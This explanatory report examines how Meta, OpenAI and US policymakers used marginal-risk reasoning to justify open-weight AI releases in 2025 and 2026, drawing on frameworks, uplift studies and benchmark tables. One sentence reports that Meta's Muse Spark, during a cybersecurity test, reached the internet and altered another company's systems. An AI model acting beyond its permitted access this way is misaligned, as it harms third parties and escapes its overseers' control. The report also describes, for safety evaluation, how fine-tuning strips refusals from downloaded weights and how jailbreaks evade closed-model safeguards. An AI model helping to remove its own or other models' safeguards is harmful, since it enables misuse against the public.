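# How AI developers have used marginal risk to justify open-weight releases since 2025

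## What marginal risk means, and the policy setting after DeepSeek

A trained AI language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a comparatively short program that runs them. Many developers keep their models closed, meaning that they hold the weights on their own servers and sell access through a website or a programming interface (an API). The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download, run and modify the model. Since 2025 several developers, including Meta and OpenAI, have defended open-weight releases by arguing that the new model adds little to what people can already do with existing models and tools. The danger that a release does add is called its marginal risk, and the size of that risk depends heavily on what the release is compared with.

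### Why publishing weights is a one-way step

Many people loosely call these models "open-source". *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that most such releases leave out the training data and the training pipeline. Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, the Chinese developer also known as Zhipu, produced the framework together. The missing parts hardly matter for misuse, because the weights are enough to run and alter the model.

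A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot take them back. It can remove the files from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, but people who have already downloaded them can keep using them and pass them on. Withdrawal is even harder for a model like Mixtral 8x7B, which the French company Mistral AI released over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no single party controls. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) note in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that licence restrictions on use are also hard to enforce and easy for a malicious user to ignore.

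Closed models have two kinds of protection against harmful answers. The developer trains the model to refuse certain requests, and the provider runs filters, keeps logs and bans accounts on its own servers. Someone who has the weights can run the model without those servers, so the second kind of protection is absent and the developer cannot see how the model is used. The downloaded model is still trained to refuse, but its refusals come from the same adjustable weights as the rest of its behavior, and a modest amount of further training can remove them. Once one person has done this and uploaded the result, others can use it without repeating the work.

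The safeguards on closed models can fail too. Users find prompts that get around refusals ("jailbreaks"), and some providers let customers fine-tune a model, which can weaken its safeguards. But a closed model's provider can respond by patching the filter or closing the account. For open models, Tse and colleagues argue that the largest take so much computing power and expertise to run and retrain that their misuse is mainly a concern with well-resourced actors. That practical limit is real today, but it weakens whenever hardware gets cheaper or somebody fits the same ability into a smaller model.

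### The subtraction, and what goes into it

Marginal risk is the risk in the world with the release minus the risk in the world without it. Absolute risk is the total danger the model poses, regardless of what else is already available. The baseline is whatever one assumes about the world without the release.

Suppose 1,000 people a year attempt some harmful task, and 30 of them succeed if they have the new model. The model's marginal risk depends on the baseline, which is how many would have succeeded without it.

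| Baseline | Successes without the new model | Successes with it | Marginal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet search, no AI | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| Internet and closed models | 15 | 30 | 15 |
| Internet, closed models and existing open-weight models | 28 | 30 | 2 |

The new model is the same in every row. A critic who cares about absolute risk looks at the 30, while a developer who uses the last row can truthfully report that the release adds 2.

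Taken literally, the definition best supports the last row, since existing open-weight models will remain available whether or not the new one is released. But the small number means little unless the existing models are nearly as good at this particular task, which similar scores on general tests don't guarantee, and people can use them about as easily. Timing also matters. If a rival is about to publish an equal model in three months anyway, even the 2 shrinks to half a success, while a closed model in the baseline may be gone next year because its provider has withdrawn it. A larger problem is that nobody observes these success rates. Developers measure how models score on tests of dangerous knowledge or skill and assume that a small gap in scores means a small gap in harm.

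Once the new model in the last row is released, it becomes part of the baseline for the next one. Twenty releases that each add 2 would add 40 in total, a problem that critics of the argument have emphasized.

### Where the idea came from

The 2024 paper by Kapoor and colleagues gave the debate its vocabulary. They wanted to know whether open models as a class increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond closed models or older technology such as web search, and they proposed six steps for finding out:

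1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Establish how much of that risk exists without open models.
3. Establish what defences exist already.
4. Look for evidence of the risk that open models add.
5. Ask how easily new or modified defences could deal with the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

When they held seven published misuse studies against these steps, six turned out to be incomplete. They were careful to say that this did not make the studies wrong, only insufficient to show an increase in risk. (Insufficient evidence of added risk is not evidence of little added risk either, a distinction that later users of the idea have sometimes blurred.)

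The method can count against openness as well as for it, and Kapoor and colleagues reached different conclusions in two cases. They judged the marginal risk low for automated discovery of software vulnerabilities, since attackers had long had tools for this and defenders could use the models too. They judged it considerable for sexualised images of real people made without their consent, because open image models let non-experts produce pictures of specific individuals, there were already victims, and plausible defences looked hard to build.

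The low rating for vulnerability discovery depended on explicit assumptions, including that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that improving models would not shift the balance sharply towards attackers. The paper also warned that the framework was not a complete basis for release decisions. The framework has no way to weigh benefits against risks and does not account for dangers nobody has thought of yet.

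In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency of the US Commerce Department, took up the same idea in a report to President Biden. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) has a narrower definition, in which a risk counts as marginal only if it meets three conditions together:

- It is greater with public weights than with a comparable closed model.
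- It is greater than the risk from other technologies, such as search engines, or from AI models too small to fall under the report's definition.
- It comes from future open-weight models over and above those already released.

The last condition is the closest precedent for the argument developers have used since 2025. NTIA included it because the agency was asking when government should restrict publication of weights, and a restriction achieves little if equivalent weights are already in circulation. It expressly said that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another one. A developer that cites low marginal risk as a reason to publish is therefore using the test in a way NTIA warned against, unless it also shows that the model itself is acceptably safe.

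NTIA found too little evidence to say either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It recommended that the government monitor the field, including how long capabilities take to appear in open models after they appear in closed ones. It also saw a problem with waiting for evidence, because most research examines models that are already out. Proof that a release was dangerous may therefore come too late to reverse the release.

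### DeepSeek R1 and the Action Plan

On January 20, 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1 under a licence that permits almost any use. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. DeepSeek reported results in mathematics and programming close to those of OpenAI's o1, a closed model released in full only the month before. A week later Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day.

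R1 raised the baseline for marginal risk in the last row of the table. People who wanted near-frontier reasoning without a provider monitoring them had previously had few options, and now they had R1. Later models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Zhipu and others raised the baseline further. Any developer considering a release could now point to a strong Chinese model that was already available to everyone. R1 also made openness a matter of national competition, because companies and researchers around the world were going to build on somebody's free models, and many people in Washington wanted those models to be American.

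That concern appears throughout the *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), which the Trump administration published in July. Its section on open weights gives several reasons for encouraging them. Startups can use them without depending on a closed provider, businesses and agencies can keep sensitive data in-house, and academics need them for rigorous experiments. Open models could also become global standards, which gives them "geostrategic value". The plan leaves the decision whether to release a model "fundamentally up to the developer" and commits the government to creating a supportive environment. Its recommended actions are about access to computing power, research resources, and adoption by small and medium-sized businesses. According to Semafor's *Trump's AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025), the support was somewhat unexpected because some in the administration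 worried that China was benefiting from knowledge the US shared.

In a separate passage on risk, the government recommends that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body, work with developers to evaluate frontier systems for national security risks such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The government's stated reasoning is that America leads in AI, so the dangers in its best models preview what adversaries will soon have. CAISI is also to examine adversaries' models for backdoors and other malicious behaviour. The evaluation passage does not distinguish between open and closed models, and the open-weight passage does not make release conditional on evaluation. So when OpenAI released its gpt-oss models two weeks after the plan, it had the government's general encouragement, but the plan provided no official finding about those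 models.

### The 2026 safety review leaves open weights out

The administration moved towards testing in 2026. An executive order of June 2 asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release, according to *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026). On August 4 officials showed companies the resulting voluntary framework, which focuses on cybersecurity. It would not apply to open-weight models, according to three people familiar with it cited in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). The Standard's *White House spares Chinese developed open weight AI models*, citing Bloomberg, reported that Chinese open-weight models were also exempt.

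The White House kept the framework private, so this account relies entirely on unnamed sources. The exclusion may not have been meant to last. Officials told industry the same day that they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models, as Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*.

The White House gave no public reason for leaving them out. Tech Brew suggested a possible reason, which is that a government review of safeguards would achieve little when anyone can strip them from downloaded weights. A review could be ineffective even if the model is dangerous, so this explanation shouldn't be confused with a finding of low marginal risk.

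Mark MacCarthy (2026) criticized the exclusion a week later in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, opposes a general ban on open models and thinks they are valuable for competition, but objects to treating publication of the weights as a reason to skip testing. For example, during a cybersecurity test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet through a testing vendor's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no sense in a rule that would exempt 1.2 for that reason from the scrutiny that applies to 1.1.

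One of the two objections MacCarthy answers is that people can remove an open model's safeguards. MacCarthy replies that people can do this to closed models too, through fine-tuning or by training a copy on the model's outputs. This seems only partly convincing, because a closed model's provider can still watch for such attempts and block them. A stronger reply is that reviewers can test what a model can do after someone has removed its safeguards, and the result stays informative however the weights are distributed.

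The other objection is that nobody can enforce a ban on a dangerous open model, since copies spread worldwide within minutes. MacCarthy replies that American law still reaches Hugging Face and the big cloud companies, and he hopes for cooperation with China on the rest. Pressure on those companies would probably keep a banned model out of ordinary businesses, but it would do much less to stop a capable attacker who already has the files.

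MacCarthy asks developers to reduce risks to "acceptable levels". This is a standard of absolute risk, so a model could fail it even if it added almost nothing to the baseline risk.

### The House report on Chinese models

On November 20, 2026, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). They examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They conclude that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used because they are cheap, customisable and close to the frontier, and that the US has no competitive open-weight alternative at the price and performance the market wants. They compare the trend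 to the spread of Huawei's network equipment, which Congress later had to pay to remove.

The chairmen's cybersecurity evidence bears most directly on marginal risk. They write that in September an American frontier developer reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete software exploits on its own. Its ability was comparable to that of Mythos Preview, an American model deemed too dangerous for general release only five months earlier. The chairmen say removing the Zhipu model's safeguards costs a few thousand dollars in computing. This evidence makes the low rating that Kapoor and colleagues gave automated vulnerability discovery in 2024 look badly out of date.

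The two measures of risk can also diverge. A developer who wanted to publish a model as capable as Mythos Preview in the autumn of 2026 could argue that it added little risk, since Zhipu had already released one. The same release in April would have added a great deal. The model's ability to write exploits, which had worried people in April, would be the same in both cases.

The chairmen also cite a series of breaches at large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese-made hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. The case is some evidence that the existing baseline is harmful. It doesn't show how much the DeepSeek model added, because that depends on what the attacker would have managed with other tools.

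Much of the political response concerns who supplies the models. The chairmen's first group of recommendations is to build an American alternative. A bill that advanced in Congress in September would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). This may well be sound industrial policy, and an American model would remove some real worries, such as dependence on Chinese suppliers or hidden behaviour that a Chinese developer had built in. But it would not address misuse, because a person who wants to break into a bank can download an American model as easily as a Chinese one and strip its refusals in the same way. Anyone who calls a particular release safe would have to test that model with its safeguards removed, state the baseline, and explain why the remaining danger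 is acceptable.

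## Meta's written release rules and how it applied them

### The Llama releases

Meta had no written framework for catastrophic risk when it released Llama 3 in July 2024. It supported the decision with two uplift studies, which measure how much better people do at a harmful task when they have the model (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024).

The cyberattack study had 62 volunteers from inside Meta, half experienced in offensive security and half novices. They attempted a simulated hacking challenge using only the internet, then another of similar difficulty using the internet and Llama 3 405B, the largest version. Meta found no significant uplift for either group. Everyone worked without the model first, so practice should, if anything, have made the model look more helpful than it was, which slightly strengthens the null result. That result still depends on the two challenges being equally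 hard.

In the chemical and biological study, teams of two had six hours to write a plan for a fictitious attack, from acquiring the agent to delivering it. Some teams had no formal training and others had a moderate amount. The control teams used only the internet, while the rest also had Llama 3 with web search, code execution and a preloaded library of hundreds of scientific papers. Specialists scored the plans for qualities such as scientific accuracy and probability of success. Meta found no significant uplift overall or in any subgroup, and judged that the release carried a low risk of making such attacks more likely. Meta mentions a power analysis but doesn't give the number of teams, so readers can't tell how small an effect the study could have detected.

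The internet without AI is the strictest baseline a developer can choose, so passing that test is fairly good evidence that absolute risk is low, at least for the tasks in the study.

Meta published much less with Llama 4 in April 2025. The model card reported no results from chemical or biological testing.

### The Frontier AI Framework of February 2025

Meta (2025) issued its written rules, the *Frontier AI Framework*, two months before Llama 4. The framework covers the company's most advanced models. In the introduction, these include models that "match or exceed" the best in existence, but the glossary definition covers only models that exceed them.

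For each model, Meta starts by picking a reference class, meaning comparable models of its own and from other developers. It uses them to predict how the new model will perform and to decide which tests and safeguards it needs. Meta then checks the model against a list of catastrophic outcomes, such as the automated break-in of a well-defended corporate network or the spread of known chemical weapons to people with little skill. An outcome is on the list only if it meets four criteria:

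- **Plausible:** Meta can identify a causal path to it and simulate part of that path.
- **Catastrophic:** the harm would be large, devastating and possibly irreversible.
- **Net new:** nobody can currently bring it about at that scale, at that cost or with those actors, using existing tools and resources.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** the harm is immediate, or nobody could feasibly stop it once it had begun.

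Each outcome has one or more threat scenarios, each describing an essential part of how the outcome could happen. Meta tests whether the model has the abilities a scenario requires and, if it does, investigates further, possibly with an uplift study. The result determines the model's risk level. Meta rewrote the levels in April 2026, and the table gives both versions.

| Level | February 2025 | April 2026 |
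|---|---|---|
| Moderate | No significant uplift towards a threat scenario. Release. | Could not substantially contribute to any scenario. Deploy. |
| High | Significant uplift, but the model does not enable a scenario. Do not release; reduce the risk to moderate. | Deployment could substantially contribute to a scenario. Deploy only with validated safeguards that bring the risk down to moderate or lower. |
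| Critical | The model would uniquely enable a scenario and Meta cannot mitigate the risk. Stop development. | Continued development could substantially contribute to a scenario, or deployment could uniquely enable one and Meta cannot mitigate the risk. Develop further only if catastrophic risks are within acceptable levels. |

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Meta 41% for risk modelling, the highest mark of any developer it scored, and credited Meta with mapping causal pathways and publishing scenarios. Meta's 2025 rules are weaker in how they treat dangerous models that already exist.

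Suppose a rival has published a model that can guide a small group through making a known chemical weapon, and Meta builds an equally capable one. Meta defines "uniquely enable" to mean that the scenario would not occur without this particular model. The rival's model already makes the scenario possible, so Meta's model is not rated critical risk. Meta also defines an uplift study as a comparison with people who have existing resources, including "existing AI models". If the control group can use the rival's model, Meta's adds no significant uplift, so it is not rated high risk either. It is therefore rated moderate, and Meta's rule for moderate-risk models is to release them. The net-new criterion can lead to the same result, because an outcome that people can already achieve with existing tools no longer belongs on the list.

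Meta's rules partly address this objection. Officially, the reference class guides testing and cannot clear a model by itself, and the leadership team can demand more tests or safeguards before approving any release. Below the critical level, Meta also promises to weigh risks against benefits. Meta could therefore refuse to publish the model in the example, but the rules don't require it to.

The line between high and critical is also hard to draw. A high-risk model "significantly enhances performance" on key tasks, while a critical-risk model is one without which the scenario would not happen. Meta concedes in a footnote that evaluation science cannot yet provide definitive numbers for uplift, and senior staff decide which rating applies. Either rating blocks an open-weight release, so the line between moderate and high matters much more for these releases, and it relies on the same unquantified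 judgement.

### Code World Model

Meta's plainest use of the comparison came on September 24, 2025, with Code World Model (CWM), a model with 32 billion parameters for writing and reasoning about code. Song, Ney and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Model Preparedness Report*, compared it with three open-weight models that anyone could already download: Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Meta's own Llama 4 Maverick. These are some of the scores:

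| Test | CWM | Qwen3-Coder | gpt-oss-120b | Llama 4 Maverick | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench hacking challenges solved, out of 40 | 10 | 10 | 11 | 7 | – |
| Meta's private software-exploit challenges solved, out of 12 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | – |
| Hazardous biology knowledge (WMDP-Bio) | 78.1% | 83.2% | 86.3% | 86.4% | – |
| Virology troubleshooting (VCT, text only) | 23.8% | 25.7% | 40.7% | 27.3% | 22.0% |
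| Finding errors in lab protocols (BioLP-Bench) | 17.7% | 12.5% | 25.0% | 15.9% | – |

In the hacking tests, each model had ten attempts at each challenge and passed if it succeeded once. None of the four models fully broke into any of ten practice machines from the training site Hack The Box. Song and colleagues concluded that CWM poses no additional frontier risks "beyond those present in the current AI ecosystem", rated its risk moderate, and gave this assessment as the reason for publishing the weights.

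The scores mostly support the claim that CWM "consistently performs at or below the level" of the other models. The claim is slightly too strong, since CWM beat Qwen3-Coder on BioLP-Bench by more than the margin of error. But an attacker can choose the best model available, and CWM scored well below the best model on that test, gpt-oss-120b. The baseline may even have been higher than the table shows, because gpt-oss-120b sometimes offered general strategy in the hacking challenges instead of carrying out the steps.

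Since Llama 3, Meta had added existing open-weight models to its baseline, a much easier standard than internet search, and its evidence now came from models answering test questions rather than from people attempting the task. The scores also include the biology results missing from Llama 4's model card. Maverick scored above the human experts on all three troubleshooting tests that had an expert figure, though the gap exceeded the margin of error only on the molecular biology test. Meta had released Maverick without publishing such results, and five months later it used the model as part of the baseline for its next release.

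The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* leaves malicious fine-tuning out of Meta's assessment because it assumes that a malicious user "is not an expert in large language model development". That's a poor assumption for an open-weight model, since a single expert can retrain it and share the result with everyone else. Meta cited a fine-tuning study that OpenAI had already published on gpt-oss, and promised to explore the approach in future.

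The omission's effect on the result is less clear. Removing refusals would probably have changed little on the multiple-choice biology tests, where models seldom refused. It could have mattered more in the hacking challenges, where Meta noticed that models sometimes described the steps without taking them, perhaps because of safety training. The effect of training the model to be better at dangerous tasks is more uncertain. The existing models can be retrained too, so the gap between them and CWM might stay the same, but some models gain more from retraining than others. CWM is also much smaller than Qwen3-Coder, which has 480 billion parameters, and should be cheaper to retrain.

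### Version 2

On April 7, 2026, Meta replaced the framework with its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which closes much of the gap that another company's dangerous model had created.

Meta now rates a model high if its deployment could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario, which Meta defines as being a material factor in the outcome. A model can be a material factor even if an attacker could have used a different one. Meta also rewrote the net-new criterion, so an outcome now counts as net new if people without access to general-purpose AI could not achieve it with existing tools. In the chemical weapon example, the outcome therefore stays on the list despite the rival's model, and Meta's own model could well be rated high.

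Meta's new rules still compare its models with others in some ways. The definition of the critical level still includes "uniquely enable", the control group in an uplift study may still use existing AI models, and Meta promises to report the reference class's results for context. But several of the new tests don't depend on other models. For example, a model that solves at least 75% of any category of simple hacking challenges within ten attempts is provisionally rated high until it has taken harder tests. CWM solved 25% of Cybench overall, so it would probably have stayed below this threshold, and Meta may not have needed the comparison with other models to clear it on hacking.

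Other changes loosen the rules. The instruction for high-risk models changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". The practical difference may be small, because the 2025 version also included an instruction to reduce such models' risk to moderate. The change for critical-risk models is more substantial, because Meta no longer commits to stopping development.

Meta applies these rules to both open and closed releases, but it assumes a stronger attacker when it publishes weights. It considers people who try to get around a closed model's refusals with clever prompts, and for open weights it also considers people who can change the model's behavior through further training. Meta also commits to training the model in the dangerous domain before an open release, to estimate the upper limit of what it can do, but it skipped this test for CWM.

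The safeguards Meta describes for a high-risk model suit closed products much better than open-weight releases. They are mainly refusals, filters and monitoring, which anyone who downloads the weights can remove or avoid. For example, Meta would require the model to respond safely to at least 80% of the requests in BioTIER, a set of biological weapons questions, and to at least 40% under typical jailbreak attacks. Meta does not expressly forbid the open release of a model rated high-risk before safeguards, but if it applies its own description of the attacker, it is hard to see how such a model could qualify.

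### Muse Spark and Muse Glimmer

Meta launched Muse Spark, a closed model, the day after it published version 2, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark*. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated April 28, rated the model high for chemical and biological risk before safeguards and moderate or lower after them. Meta found that Muse Spark performed well above experts on practical biology tests, and the company could not rule out that the model would substantially contribute to a threat scenario.

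One set of results shows how far the reasoning had moved since CWM. Working with outside specialists, Meta wrote 44 tasks that it considered real bottlenecks for an attacker. Muse Spark scored 66.7% on the chemical tasks, 50.0% on the biological ones and 92.0% on operational matters such as planning and avoiding detection. The strongest open-weight model in the comparison, which Meta did not name, scored 53.3%, 56.3% and 92.0%. With numbers like these, a developer following the CWM argument could have said that Muse Spark added little to what people could already download. Meta rated it high anyway. (The scores are rough. There were few tasks, the unnamed model also graded everyone's answers, and specialists disagreed about how to define success.)

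Meta released Muse Spark in its Meta AI assistant but did not offer an API. The safeguards included refusals, detection of persistent misuse and monitoring of long-term behavior. Meta again left out malicious fine-tuning, this time with good reason, because users would not have the weights. In May, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said Muse Spark was unsuitable for open release. His statement fits the rating, since most of those safeguards depend on Meta running the model.

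In August Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion parameters that runs on a good home computer. Meta had distilled it from Muse Spark, training the smaller model to imitate the larger one. According to *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), the only objective for most of the initial training was to match Muse Spark's probabilities for the next piece of text. The licence allows people to modify the model freely, and Meta encourages them to fine-tune it.

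Meta makes its safety case in the model card, *Muse-Glimmer-30B-GGUF*. It argues that version 2 of its framework does not apply to Muse Glimmer because the model is generally less capable than Muse Spark and therefore not "Frontier AI". Meta assessed the model anyway as a precaution and rated it moderate or lower in every domain.

The exemption is weak evidence that a model is safe. Muse Spark posed a high chemical and biological risk before safeguards, and a less capable model can still be dangerous. Muse Spark was also closed, so it did not give anyone the same abilities without Meta's safeguards.

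The chemical and biological tests are more informative. Muse Glimmer scored about as well as two open-weight models of similar size, Gemma4-31B and Qwen3.6-27B, and below the much larger Kimi K3 on all six tests in the card. On virology troubleshooting, for example, it scored 37.0%, against 43.5% for Gemma, 33.7% for Qwen and 48.0% for Kimi K3. Meta concludes that the release is unlikely to "materially enable new threats". Meta made the same argument for CWM, and it is reasonable given these scores. But the comparison is weak evidence about absolute risk, since human experts had scored only 22.0% on the text-only version of the virology test in the CWM report. The bottleneck tasks are better evidence of absolute risk. Meta also rated Muse Glimmer moderate or lower on those, but the card doesn't give the scores.

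Meta ran no separate cybersecurity risk assessment for Muse Glimmer. It inferred the rating from Muse Spark, a stronger model that had been rated moderate or lower. The inference has a gap because Meta had assessed Muse Spark as a closed product. That earlier rating was based mainly on the model's limited hacking ability, but also on refusals and misuse monitoring, and Meta had not tried fine-tuning the model. Version 2 calls for fine-tuning in cyber tests of open-weight models, but the Muse Glimmer card reports no such test in any domain. Meta can answer that the requirement covers only Frontier AI, which would exempt Muse Glimmer.

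### The release of Muse Spark 1.2

Meta had also promised to open Muse Spark 1.2, the release MacCarthy discussed in August when he argued that open models should face government review. Meta published the weights on October 15, 2026, as Muse Spark Open. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes an 816-billion-parameter model that can run on a high-end Mac desktop. On the same day, PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) announced tools for fine-tuning it.

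The argument for Muse Glimmer does not apply to Muse Spark 1.2. Under Version 2, a model also counts as Frontier AI if it is likely to be at least as advanced as one that Meta has already found could substantially contribute to a catastrophe without safeguards. The original Muse Spark is such a model, so Muse Spark 1.2 could fall outside the definition only if it were weaker in the relevant domain. Meta also lists moving from a closed product to an open release as an example of a change that requires an updated preparedness report.

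Meta claims only to have the most capable American open-weight model. Stronger Chinese models would reduce the marginal risk of the release, but under version 2 a lower marginal risk is not enough to move a model from high risk to moderate. To satisfy its own rules, Meta would have to show that 1.2 remains below high risk even after training in the dangerous domains, or that its safeguards still work against someone who can retrain the model. To show that the risk remains below high, Meta would also have to explain what had changed since April, when it could not rule out a substantial contribution from the first Muse Spark.

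## Fine-tuning experiments by OpenAI and Thinking Machines

On August 5, 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, two reasoning models with 117 billion and 21 billion parameters. Before the release, its researchers fine-tuned copies of the larger model to make them as capable as possible in biology and hacking, then compared them with models already in use. OpenAI published the results, but not the copies, seven weeks before Meta released Code World Model without a fine-tuning test.

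### OpenAI's two questions

The company wanted to answer two questions, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025):

- Could an attacker fine-tune gpt-oss-120b to reach High capability in biology and chemistry, or in cybersecurity?
- Would the release significantly advance the biological capabilities of open-weight models?

OpenAI asked whether fine-tuning could bring its model to High capability, which is a test of absolute risk, and whether releasing the model would advance what open-weight models can do, which is a test of marginal risk. It answered no to both, though the model card limits the second question to biology.

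OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, classifies a model as High capability if it could significantly increase the risk from existing routes to severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In biology and chemistry, the model would have to give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools available in 2021 could provide. In cybersecurity, it would have to remove bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets.

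The 2021 baseline predates ChatGPT, so a rival's dangerous model cannot raise it and make OpenAI's own model look harmless by comparison. Meta's 2025 rules had the weakness of allowing this.

OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it deploys a model rated High. Its examples are monitoring users, limiting access to trusted people, and refusals that withstand jailbreaks. None of these works reliably once the weights are public, so the High threshold is in practice close to an upper limit for open releases, though OpenAI does not describe it that way.

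OpenAI does consider other developers' models in one clause, titled "Marginal risk", which allows it to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents this as a response to a changed risk landscape. Under its own conditions, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the release has happened, judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to support that claim.

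OpenAI could hardly meet the requirement for stronger safeguards with an open-weight model, because anyone could remove those safeguards. It had judged gpt-oss to be below the High threshold, so it didn't need the clause for that release.

### The simulated attacker

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, describe the fine-tuning experiments. They assumed an attacker with machine-learning expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data, and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. This attacker could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. (The limit is probably more about expertise than money. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, which would cost several million dollars at ordinary rental prices.)

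The team first trained the model to comply with requests it would normally refuse. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and with some care the team preserved the model's general abilities. They then trained one version to do biology tasks with a web browser and another to solve hacking challenges with a command line. For both, they used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training makes successful approaches more likely.

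For comparison, the researchers chose OpenAI's closed model o3 and three open-weight models: DeepSeek's R1-0528, an update of R1; Moonshot AI's Kimi K2; and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking. In the biology tests, they used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, to approximate what an attacker could get by jailbreaking a closed model.

### Biology results

OpenAI used four main biology tests. Gryphon Free Response consists of long written questions about creating a biological threat. Tacit Knowledge tests practical know-how that is hard to find in print. In ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench, the model must find what went wrong in a laboratory procedure, but the procedures in TroubleshootingBench come from scientists' own work and are not online.

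| Test | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against experts | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | About 20% | Above | Within noise of all three |
| Tacit Knowledge | 80% (consensus answer), 63% (80th percentile) | Between the two | Comparable to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | 54% (consensus answer), 42% (median) | Below both | Slightly better than R1-0528 |
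| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% (80th percentile) | Below | Significantly better than all three |

The case that gpt-oss was below High in biology relied heavily on the two laboratory tests. The fine-tuned model answered written questions very well but fell short of experts at debugging procedures, even after the team added training data aimed at this weakness. It also scored below o3 on three of the four tests. On Tacit Knowledge, Wallace and colleagues put it one point ahead of o3, whereas o3 scored highest in OpenAI's model card. The paper's results are for a near-final version of gpt-oss and the card's are for the released one, so small differences are unsurprising.

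SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests with OpenAI, covering pathogens, molecular biology, virology troubleshooting and rare specialist knowledge. On average, the fine-tuned gpt-oss performed about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than R1-0528 with web browsing. SecureBio also tried biological design tasks and manual probing, and found gpt-oss generally better than R1-0528 but below o3 in reliability and depth.

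OpenAI's answer on marginal risk fits most of these results, but it fits the TroubleshootingBench results less well. Both the original and fine-tuned gpt-oss beat all three rival open-weight models on that test by a statistically significant margin. OpenAI built the test during this assessment, partly because a reviewer wanted one whose answers could not have leaked into training data, which makes it one of the more informative comparisons. This suggests that gpt-oss added some biology capability, and Wallace and colleagues accept that it may contribute "a small amount of net-new biorisk capabilities".

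### Hacking results

Fine-tuning achieved much less in cybersecurity. On professional-level hacking challenges, with 12 attempts at each, the fine-tuned model scored 3 percentage points below o3. Its improvement over the original gpt-oss was within the margin of error. The team also tried five simulated networks in which the model had to chain several steps into a complete attack. No model completed any of them unaided. (Wallace and colleagues imply that models had some success with hints, whereas the model card reports none.)

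The original gpt-oss never refused these tasks, so training it not to refuse made little difference. Browsing didn't help much either. Most failures had little to do with hacking knowledge. The model misjudged time limits, mishandled its tools, or gave up on promising approaches too soon. This explains why specialised training produced only a small gain. It also limits how long the finding stays useful, because a later model that is better at long tasks in general could be much better at hacking without special training.

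Repeated attempts could also raise the success rate. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. They thought this might be practical for a well-funded attacker searching public code for flaws, but might deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

Wallace and colleagues also asked whether gpt-oss was better at hacking than frontier models. They compared it only with o3, so they could not show how much hacking capability it added beyond existing open-weight models. Meta later provided some of that evidence in its tests for Code World Model, where gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-Coder did about equally well on the hacking challenges.

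### Limits of the comparison

Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss but not its open-weight rivals, because they lacked the capacity to do it for every model. An attacker could fine-tune those rivals too, so the experiment probably overstates how much risk gpt-oss adds. This makes a finding of small marginal risk more convincing, but nobody knows how much of the lead over R1-0528 would remain if both models had received the same training. Giving R1-0528 a browser made the comparison only slightly fairer.

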